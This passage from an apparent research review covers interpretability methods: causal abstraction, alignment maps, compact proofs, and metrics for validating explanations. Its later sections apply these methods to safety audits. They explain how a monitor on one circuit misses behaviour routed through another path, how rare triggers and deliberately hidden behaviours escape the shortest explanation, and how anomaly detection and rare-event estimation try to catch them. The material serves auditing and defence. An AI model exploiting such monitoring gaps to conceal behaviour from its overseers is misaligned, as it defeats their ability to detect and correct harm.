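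A correct decomposition could still give an incomplete account of a single output. Suppose a decomposition of the two-path AND network has a separate piece for each path. When both inputs are 1, VPD can give path one an importance of 1 and path two an importance of 0. The adversary can only remove pieces marked as unimportant, so it may remove any part of path two, but path one remains and keeps the output at 1. Marking both paths as important would raise the count of important pieces from one to two, so the penalty is lower when one is left out.

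VPD makes a short description less likely to misrepresent the network's mechanism, because it rules out lookup tables, hidden cancellations and computations that the network's architecture couldn't perform. But it doesn't guarantee that the pieces it marks as important on an input are the only ones that could have produced the output. To find a second path to the same output, a researcher has to remove the marked pieces from the network and calculate the importances again.

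## Comparing algorithms that all pass causal tests

Removing parts of a network shows which parts a behaviour depends on, but researchers who agree about the parts can still disagree about the algorithm those parts carry out. They usually try to settle this by testing whether each algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to states of the network, so that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. More than one algorithm can pass this test on the same network, and how many pass depends mostly on which correspondences we accept.

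### Swapping states between inputs

The researcher first writes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then constructs an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The map must be reversible so that changed values can be translated back into activations. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces one variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. This is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a translation step before and after. The researcher makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's. The share of interventions on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA.

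Researchers rarely write the map by hand. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search. It fixes how many dimensions each variable gets, then trains the map by gradient descent so that swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

The following example is adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The task has four binary inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the answer is 1 if both pairs, (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), match or if neither does. The two-step algorithm sets P to 1 if *a* = *b*, sets Q to 1 if *c* = *d*, and answers 1 if P = Q. The one-step algorithm computes the answer from all four inputs without any intermediate variable.

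Now suppose a network has two hidden units. Unit 1 equals 1 if *a* = *b*. Unit 2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on the output.

The one-step algorithm has an IIA of 1, because swapping unit 2 always produces the source's answer. For the two-step algorithm, suppose we first read P from unit 1. Swapping unit 1 never changes the output, but the algorithm predicts a change whenever the two inputs have different values of P. That happens for half of all random pairs, so the IIA is 0.5. We can instead choose a map that still reads P from unit 1 and sets Q to 1 if units 1 and 2 are equal. The table shows a swap with the base input 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input 1, 0, 0, 0.

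| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's P, using the map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's unit 1, without the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the algorithm has P = Q = 0 and predicts 1, and the network outputs 1. Its prediction matches the network's output for every other pair of inputs, so the two-step algorithm also has an IIA of 1.

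The last row, where changing unit 1 had no effect, is consistent with the two-step algorithm. According to the map, changing unit 1 alone changes both P and Q, and the two changes cancel. Each setting of the two units corresponds to exactly one setting of P and Q, so the two accounts predict the same result for every intervention on these units.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter and colleagues prove that this kind of success is very general. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, as judged by swaps of states that real inputs produce, if five assumptions hold:

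1. The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
2. No two inputs put any layer of the network in the same state.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the state and compute each variable's value by running the algorithm itself. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's new output, and the third assumption guarantees that some state makes the later layers produce it. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues compare the result to extreme overfitting.

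The theorem need not hold for networks that discard information. In one network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the same task, the first layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), ReLU(*c* − *d*) and ReLU(*d* − *c*). Another algorithm, which checks whether *a* = *c* and whether *b* = *d* and answers 1 if the two results agree, is right on all sixteen binary inputs. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both leave all four units at 0, although *a* = *c* only in the first. No map can recover the lost information, so this algorithm fails the causal test at that layer however complicated the map is. Information loss may rule out few algorithms in language models, though. Sutter and colleagues show that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives every input its own state, at least if it computes with exact real numbers.

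They also trained maps to see whether these alignments can be found in practice. Their first network was a three-layer MLP that had learned the same matching task, with short lists of numbers in place of bits. With linear maps (rotations and reflections of the activations), the two-step algorithm's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network holds P and Q in its earlier layers. When the map was a small reversible neural network, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network holds P and Q. Such a map also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

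Another algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network held the information but the map was too small to use it, so a map can exist even if no one can train it.

The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm picks the right name using one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and much of the ability must have come from the map.

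In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model began to acquire the task at about step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the linear map better reflects what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear map may have learned part of the task too.

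The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that if we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but if we allow any map, nearly every algorithm passes. It is unclear how often linear maps miss such variables in practice. Researchers have found clearly nonlinear codes in small recurrent networks, but Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with such a code in a pretrained large language model.

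When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the IIA was low. The maps had done well on new sentences, so an ordinary held-out test set wasn't enough to expose the problem. This suggests that researchers should also test maps on whole kinds of input left out of training, such as a separate set of names.

### Counting the map

An explanation includes its map, so the map's length counts towards the total. In the small example, the two-step algorithm takes three equality gates. The one-step algorithm also takes three, because its function of four inputs needs that many to write down. The algorithms alone are equally long, but the two-step algorithm needs a fourth gate in its map to compute Q, while we can read the one-step algorithm's answer directly from unit 2. Counting the map therefore favours the one-step algorithm, which matches how we built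 the network.

The same reasoning applies when the map itself computes the algorithm's intermediate values. Suppose a layer only copies the four inputs. To align the two-step algorithm with that layer, the map has to compute both P and Q, which brings the total to five gates. Steps that the network doesn't perform appear twice in such an explanation, once in the algorithm and once in the map.

But a linear explanation can be longer than a nonlinear one. A general rotation of 16 units has 120 free angles, which take 960 bits at 8 bits each. The nonlinear rule "Q is 1 if units 1 and 2 are equal" takes about 12 bits, with 4 for the type of gate and 4 to name each unit. So a limit on length and a restriction to linear maps can rule out different explanations.

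The count also has to include the work the map performs. Suppose we measure a map by the length of the shortest program that computes it, given the network's weights and the algorithm. The program could try inputs until one produces the observed state, run the algorithm with the swapped value, and then try inputs until one produces the required answer. This program needs only a few lines, so it could well be shorter than the rotation, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Measuring length rules out a map that does the computing only if each operation performed adds to the length, as in a gate count, or if we also count running time.

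Even then, some algorithms remain tied. For example, one layer might hold three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, in separate units, and the next layer might add all three at once. In one account, the network adds *x* and *y* first, and in another, it adds *y* and *z* first. To test the first account, we rotate the axes of the first two units by 45 degrees, so that one new axis carries *x* + *y* and the other *x* − *y*, apart from a constant factor. If the base values are 1, 2, 3 and the source values are 4, 5, 7, replacing the base's *x* + *y* with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the first account predicts. Replacing *y* + *z* in the same way gives 1 + 12 = 13, as the second account predicts.

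Both accounts have an IIA of 1. Each algorithm uses two additions, and each map is linear and needs one angle. Both are wrong if they mean that the network computes a partial sum before the total. A third account, in which the network adds all three inputs at once, needs no rotation and is shorter than either, but a researcher who compared only the first two would have no reason to think of it. Looking for a component that computes a partial sum would help the researcher notice the error, since this network has none.

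### Rocks that compute

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before interpretability researchers did. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple view of what it takes to implement a computation, ordinary physical objects implement every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. A warming rock also passes through a series of distinct physical states. To make it implement an automaton that goes A, B, A, B, we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth B. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

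David Chalmers replied that this labelling covers only what happened to the rock. He argued that a real implementation must also behave as the computation specifies in circumstances that didn't arise, and that separate components of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument, because every algorithm counts as implemented even when its causal structure must match the system's.

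Tyler Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* proposes that, among interpretations that get the counterfactuals right, we should prefer the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. This is much like counting the map, and it handles the rock fairly well. To cover a thousand irregular steps of a two-state automaton, the rock's map must either list about 1,000 bits or contain a program that computes the automaton's states, whereas a machine built for the job needs only a short map. But a program inside the map adds at most roughly its own length, so the penalty is smallest for short algorithms, which are the ones people most like to find in networks. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so the slow search from the previous example would pass easily.

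Geiger and colleagues are instead willing to say that a network implements every algorithm we can map onto it, since such a map tells us how to control the network. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. They mainly want a good explanation to predict what happens on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If she uses the two-step algorithm and has a general idea of sameness, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that doesn't reflect how she works gives us no reason to expect this.

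Simplicity enters their argument indirectly. Researchers tend to propose compact, general algorithms, and some evidence suggests that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour compression. A simple ascription may therefore be more likely to predict well. This is a reasonable hope, but the evidence on training mostly concerns the functions that networks learn, not their internal steps. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues cite, offers better support. It found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. We can compare any two explanations in this way by finding the maps for each on one kind of input and testing which set better predicts the network's failures on another.

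A simpler account may also be preferable even when it fits the network less well. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An account that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. The plain two-step account doesn't, but it lets us say that the network misrepresented that pair and answered wrongly as a result. That is more useful to someone who wants to repair the network, provided they also know about the exception.

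### Rivals and levels of detail

Two algorithms that both pass may both be true, because one can be a coarser version of the other. In the hand-built network with ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*), a detailed account of this pair of units has three states: *a* is larger, *b* is larger, or they are equal. A coarser account merges the first two states into "different" and keeps "equal". To check whether the coarser account leaves out anything that matters, we swap the two merged states and see whether later layers give the same answer, which they do in this network.

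Two of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on the MLP are related in the same way. One has variables for both comparisons, while the other has a variable only for the first pair and does everything else in a single step. If both have a high IIA, the results don't conflict. Merging states cannot, however, turn "compare *a* with *b*" into "compare *a* with *c*".

Keeping the shorter of two accounts is fairly safe if they are compatible, because the worst outcome is missing detail, but if they are rivals, the shorter one may be false. So it is worth trying to derive each account from the other before comparing their lengths.

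### Turning an explanation into a proof

The length of a map leaves out running time, which is central to *compact proofs*, the accuracy guarantees that Gross, Agrawal and others developed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee or one that takes less time to check, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. It can grade explanations found by any other method.

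*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. This figure must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is nonsense. The verifier first uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. For each input, it then finds how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network, and how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove at worst. If the right answer leads by 5 and the deviations can remove at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If they could remove 6, the verifier can't count the input as correct. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs it can count.

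A map that does the computing itself does not help an explanation here. The verifier has to bound the difference between the real network and the idealised one, and each verification step adds to the running time. A false explanation usually leaves a large difference, which weakens the guarantee.

The first compact proofs covered one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers. The proof for one part of the computation was hard to shorten, and the proofs revealed nothing new about the networks. The main obstacle was compounding errors that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls structureless. When the real weights differ from the ideal ones without any pattern, a proof has to cover the worst case. For example, if each of ten steps could at most double an error, the proof must allow for a factor of 1,024, even though the errors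 may mostly cancel.

### Three explanations of one kind of network

Wu and colleagues used verifiers to compare previously published explanations of the same kind of network. These networks combine elements of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, uses its ReLU units to multiply the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that each neuron works with *cosets*, sets such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel when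 the combined rearrangement belongs to its set. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of the rearrangements outside the set.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each object. The circuit has one or sometimes several neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. If every pair is present, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer. In the idealised network, the right answer then has the same lead on all 14,400 inputs, and the verifier can find that lead with a single run.

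They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and proved an accuracy of 100%. The verifier based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it treats the multiplication performed by the ReLU units as a black box. The time saved would grow with the size of the group. With ten times as many elements and the same number of neurons, checking every input would take about 1,000 times as long, while their verifier would take about 100 times as long.

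The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked certain pairs of vectors, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied from pair to pair. The guarantee averaged 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither defect.

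Causal tests had not picked out the best explanation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reported interventions that seemed to agree with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where they knew the account couldn't hold, and the results again seemed to agree with it. They conclude that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one. A proof with a tight guarantee, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the verifier built from the explanation relies on too many worst-case assumptions.

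The earlier accounts were partly right. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the shuffled-vector form exactly when they have both the matrix property and the coset property. Each of the two published explanations gave half of a description of single neurons, and neither covered how the neurons combine. Choosing the shorter explanation would have discarded the other half of that description.

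The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled earlier researchers. The more common kind's smallest set of vectors has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other kind's smallest set has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100. Across all the kinds of matrix for this group, networks learn a kind more often the fewer vectors its smallest set has. This is some evidence that training favours the smaller circuit here, and it bears on how the network implements the function, not just which function it computes.

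Even a tight guarantee isn't always enough to choose between explanations. In the network that adds three numbers, the two false accounts of the order of addition would support the same guarantee in the same time, because both describe the same sum.

### Which causal scores catch a wrong explanation

Proofs are still out of reach for large networks, so researchers will keep relying on scores such as IIA. The group that counted circuits in XOR networks has since tested such scores on ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*). The systems include a gas of particles that roughly obeys the ideal gas law, a 1970s microprocessor modeled down to its transistors, and a transformer whose weights come from a compiled sorting program. For each system, the researchers also made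 explanations they knew to be wrong, then checked whether each of more than thirty metrics could distinguish the right explanations from the wrong ones.

Only causal metrics did so reliably. The metrics that failed included compression-based scores, such as a version of MDL that adds a complexity penalty to the output error. In six further experiments, Méloux and colleagues designed wrong explanations that either can't be distinguished from the correct one by observation or fail only under particular interventions. No metric based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content detected them consistently.

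IIA caught only two of the six. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss an intermediate variable that behaves wrongly. Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the *causal abstraction error*, which can intervene on several variables at once and compares intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, to test whether they are irrelevant. Without this last step, the metric missed two of the six, one of which involved a hidden variable that influenced the others. With it, the metric caught all six.

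The same people designed the six experiments and the winning metric, so the metric's perfect record needs independent confirmation. Only two of the benchmark's main systems have omitted parts to disturb. In one of the six experiments, disturbing the omitted parts made the test less sensitive because it sometimes raised the correct explanation's error too.

The metric also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. They reduce the risk by letting each part of the system belong to at most one variable. That would exclude the map that let the two-step algorithm pass, where unit 1 contributes to both P and Q. But it would also exclude most rotations, because a rotation typically spreads each variable over many units. Researchers who think networks spread variables this way would have to rotate the activations first,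 which would again leave them free to choose the map.

The number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation depends on how often it fails. For most systems, 30 were enough. Méloux and colleagues also tested a false account of the sorting transformer that fails only when the first item in the list is the smallest. A random list of length *n* has a 1 in *n* chance of meeting this condition, and the number of interventions required grew in proportion to *n*. If an explanation fails on one input in a million, it takes about three million random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

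## Deciding what an audit can leave out

An explanation that fails on one input in a million can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. An auditor examines a trained network to decide whether it has some property that matters for its safe use, and that property determines which omissions the auditor can accept.

### Four audit questions

The two-path network shows the differences. Two identical paths each compute AND, and a final OR combines their outputs. Suppose an auditor has only the short explanation that path one computes *a* AND *b* and its value becomes the output.

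An auditor who only wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs can safely leave out path two, but will then be wrong about whether removing path one removes the network's ability to compute AND.

Suppose an output of 1 is dangerous, and the auditor puts a monitor on path one that raises an alarm whenever that path outputs 1. The monitor catches every dangerous output, because both paths are active whenever the output is 1. Leaving out path two, which made the removal fail, therefore does no harm here. Conversely, if both paths depend on a signal from a unit that always outputs 1, removing that unit stops the behaviour, but monitoring it is useless because its value never changes.

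The monitor on path one fails if the behaviour can occur while that path is inactive. Suppose path two also outputs 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, an input that almost never occurs. The short explanation is still very accurate on ordinary inputs, but it is wrong about the one input that the monitor misses. An auditor checking whether a rare input triggers harm therefore can't leave out a part merely because it did nothing in tests.

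| Audit question | Usually safe to leave out | Unsafe to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How does the network behave on ordinary inputs? | Backups and the order of internal steps | Kinds of input that users send but the tests lack |
| Does removing a part remove a capability? | How the part computes its result | Anything that can do the same job, including an idle backup |
| Will a monitor on one part catch a behaviour? | Duplicates that are active only when the monitored part is | Any route to the behaviour that leaves the monitored part quiet |
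| Does some rare input trigger harm? | Parts that someone has shown can't contribute to the harm | Parts that were merely inactive in tests |

### When a rare mechanism enters the shortest description

A search for the shortest explanation will usually leave out a mechanism that rarely acts. Suppose it takes L bits to describe a mechanism that produces a harmful output when some trigger is present. The trigger occurs on a fraction p of inputs, and including the mechanism saves c bits each time, because the explanation no longer needs a correction there. Over N samples the expected saving is N·p·c bits, so including the mechanism shortens the description, on average, only if

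N·p·c > L.

Suppose p is one in a million and L is 200 bits. An output that the explanation gave a one-in-a-million probability takes about 20 bits to encode, so c = 20 is reasonable. Including the mechanism is then expected to shorten the total description only if there are more than 10 million samples. With 100,000 samples, the expected saving is 2 bits and describing the mechanism takes 200, so leaving it out is correct by MDL's standard.

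These are averages, and the number of triggers varies from one dataset to another. The mechanism saves more bits than it adds once the data contain at least 11 triggers, and the auditor needs about 17 million samples to have a 95% chance of getting that many. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs, each occurrence saves about 30 bits, and the number of samples needed on average rises to about 6.7 billion.

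A harmful output that occurs once in a million requests can still matter in use. If a model answers 10 million requests a day, that output appears about ten times a day. An audit with 100,000 independent samples has a 90% chance of missing it. If the auditor sees no failures in those samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000, or about 300 failures a day.

### Weighting by harm and searching for worst cases

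An auditor could give harmful outputs more weight. If each one counts w times as much as an ordinary output, the condition becomes N·p·c·w > L. With 100,000 samples, any weight above 100 is enough on average. For w = 1,000, the expected saving is 2,000 bits, ten times the length of the mechanism. But nine out of ten sets of 100,000 samples contain no trigger, and the saving on those sets is 0 whatever the weight. Weighting helps when the auditor has already found a harmful example that would have too little effect on an unweighted average.

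Choosing the inputs differently helps more. If the auditor can make the trigger appear in one of every 100 inputs, the threshold falls from 10 million samples to 1,000. For a medical assistant, this might mean testing many more questions about overdoses than patients would normally ask. The auditor then has to correct for the unusual mix when estimating how often the failure will happen in use.

With a limit on the largest error, one triggering input rules out an explanation that omits the mechanism, unless the explanation lists that input as an exception. Each exception adds about 20 bits and the mechanism adds 200, so including the mechanism is shorter only when there are more than ten exceptions. An auditor should prefer the mechanism well before that, because a list covers only the inputs somebody has already found.

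If someone has hidden a behaviour in a network, ordinary samples may contain no trace of it, so its absence from the shortest explanation is not evidence that the network lacks it.

### Worst-case tests of published circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it agrees with the network on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the inputs where the two differ most, for three published circuits. The first is the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences about Mary and John. The second, in the same model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

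For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary input and replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted input. They then measured the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
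|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Parameter name | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name-moving | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The name-moving circuit often did worst when the sentence involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. An average over many objects would hide such a part. For the parameter-name circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real input didn't contain it. The later-year circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

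This test is harsher than the one these circuits originally passed. In the original test for the name-moving task, the corrupted sentences differed from the ordinary ones only in the names, but here they could also differ in the place and the object. Some of the divergence may therefore come from information that the replacement values introduced.

In another respect the test is lenient, because its worst case is only the worst of a random sample. The researchers calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, and that 31,236 are enough for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Neither limit applies to inputs beyond its percentile, where a one-in-a-million trigger could lie. The name-moving data also used only eight different objects.

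*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical tests to six circuits, including these three. In the *equivalence* test, the circuit and the network should outscore each other about equally often. In the *independence* test, the network's scores with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the whole network's scores. In the *minimality* test, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

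| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits, built into the model by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Parameter name | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name-moving | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, the name-moving and later-year circuits matched the network significantly better than random circuits with up to 90% as many edges as the whole model, so they aren't arbitrary. But an auditor who wants to remove a capability needs a circuit that passes a test like the one for independence. Of the four circuits researchers had found in trained models, only the induction circuit, from a small model, passed the independence test.

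Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that there was no significant evidence against the circuit in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of each difference, so a circuit that fails disastrously on one input in a million would pass.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and about 20% from the name-moving circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the network. Yet the later-year circuit did best in the worst-case test. Unnecessary edges make an explanation longer, but for most audit questions they are much less dangerous than missing ones. When two circuits are close in length and an auditor can't tell which is right, keeping the edges of both is usually safer.

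Later methods, such as Hadad and colleagues' proofs and VPD's adversary, use worst cases during the search instead of only at the end.

### Alarms for unfamiliar causes

An auditor may not know what harm to look for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* for this situation. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, describes it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

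The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will see over the next hour. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in the vault, but they will also show one if a thief tampers with them. The auditor wants to tell these cases apart, but the predicted pictures are the same. The paper proposes finding out why the model predicts a diamond on trusted data, then raising an alarm when it predicts one for some other reason.

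In the altered two-path network, path two also responds to a rare input on which path one stays at 0. Suppose the explanation from trusted data is that path one produces every output of 1. On the rare input, the output is 1 while path one is at 0, so the explanation fails and the alarm goes off. The explanation is incomplete, but it is useful because it specifies the normal route. The shorter explanation "*a* AND *b*" doesn't specify a route, so the auditor could only check whether the output is right for the input, which is impossible when nobody knows the right output.

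Omissions in such an explanation tend to cause false alarms. If the explanation leaves out a harmless backup path, the alarm goes off every time that path is active. If the auditor responds by adding every observed path to the list of normal causes, the list may end up including the path that produces the harm.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but that none was effective across all the models and tasks they tried. They think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

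One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says ARC has put most of this work "on the back burner" while it studies why models perform well at all.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

ARC's other main application is to known harms that are too rare to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model, given inputs from a specified distribution, produces an output that a test recognises as harmful. If an auditor draws n samples and the probability is far below 1/n, the estimate will almost always be 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

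Knowing the network's structure can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by watching for the failure would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities and multiplying them would take only about 3 million.

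The saving depends entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent, which also makes the explanation short. Suppose the explanation omits a shared cause that makes all three conditions true on one input in a billion. The real probability of failure is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input, so the data would hardly ever reveal the mistake.

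Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on small transformers, using single output tokens as stand-ins for harmful behaviour. Some search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Another splits each recorded activation into the part that points towards the target token and the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand recorded activations give a million combinations, a few of which may produce a token that no sampled input produced. Hilton reports that the white-box methods beat naive sampling, though recombining activations did worse than searching.

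*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no triggering input and so estimated exactly 0. Recombining activations avoids this but treats the two pieces as independent, and in practice its estimates are mostly too high. Parulekar and Liu also criticise the earlier evaluation for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

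Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million, but no single stage is hard to sample. To move between stages, the method generates new activations from a fitted description of typical activations, so its estimates are reliable only if that description is also accurate for extreme activations, where there are few data to check it.

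Which method is best depends on which errors matter. One standard penalty for a true probability q and an estimate r is

q/r − ln(q/r) − 1.

The penalty is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of 0. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of penalties that stay finite at 0 and let the auditor choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the two counted about equally, their method did better than recombining activations in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

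### Explanations as large as the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious aim, which is to find a general method that does at least as well as sampling. Under its matching sampling principle, roughly, every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling would in the same computing time. ARC doesn't require this explanation to be short in the usual sense. It may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, since an algorithm will use it.

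An early version of the principle had a loophole. If an explanation is judged on only one question, such as how often the network fails, it can consist of just the answer, which is very short but reveals nothing about the mechanism. ARC's remedy is to require good answers on average to many randomly chosen questions about the network. An auditor can similarly test an explanation on interventions its author didn't choose.

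ARC also wants the estimate to be *mechanistic*, meaning that it must not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 tested outputs as 1 and the rest as 0 on average. This estimate is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that a short explanation of that fact would then exist and that the estimator would use it.

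The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs no samples and beats random sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. A trained network contains much more structure, which an auditor cares about.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, questions whether such explanations can be found for trained networks. Some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if an auditor also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, the audit leaves out the behavior it was meant to explain. The researcher saw no principled way to decide which facts can go unexplained, or to stop the search from using up its computing budget on details that don't matter.

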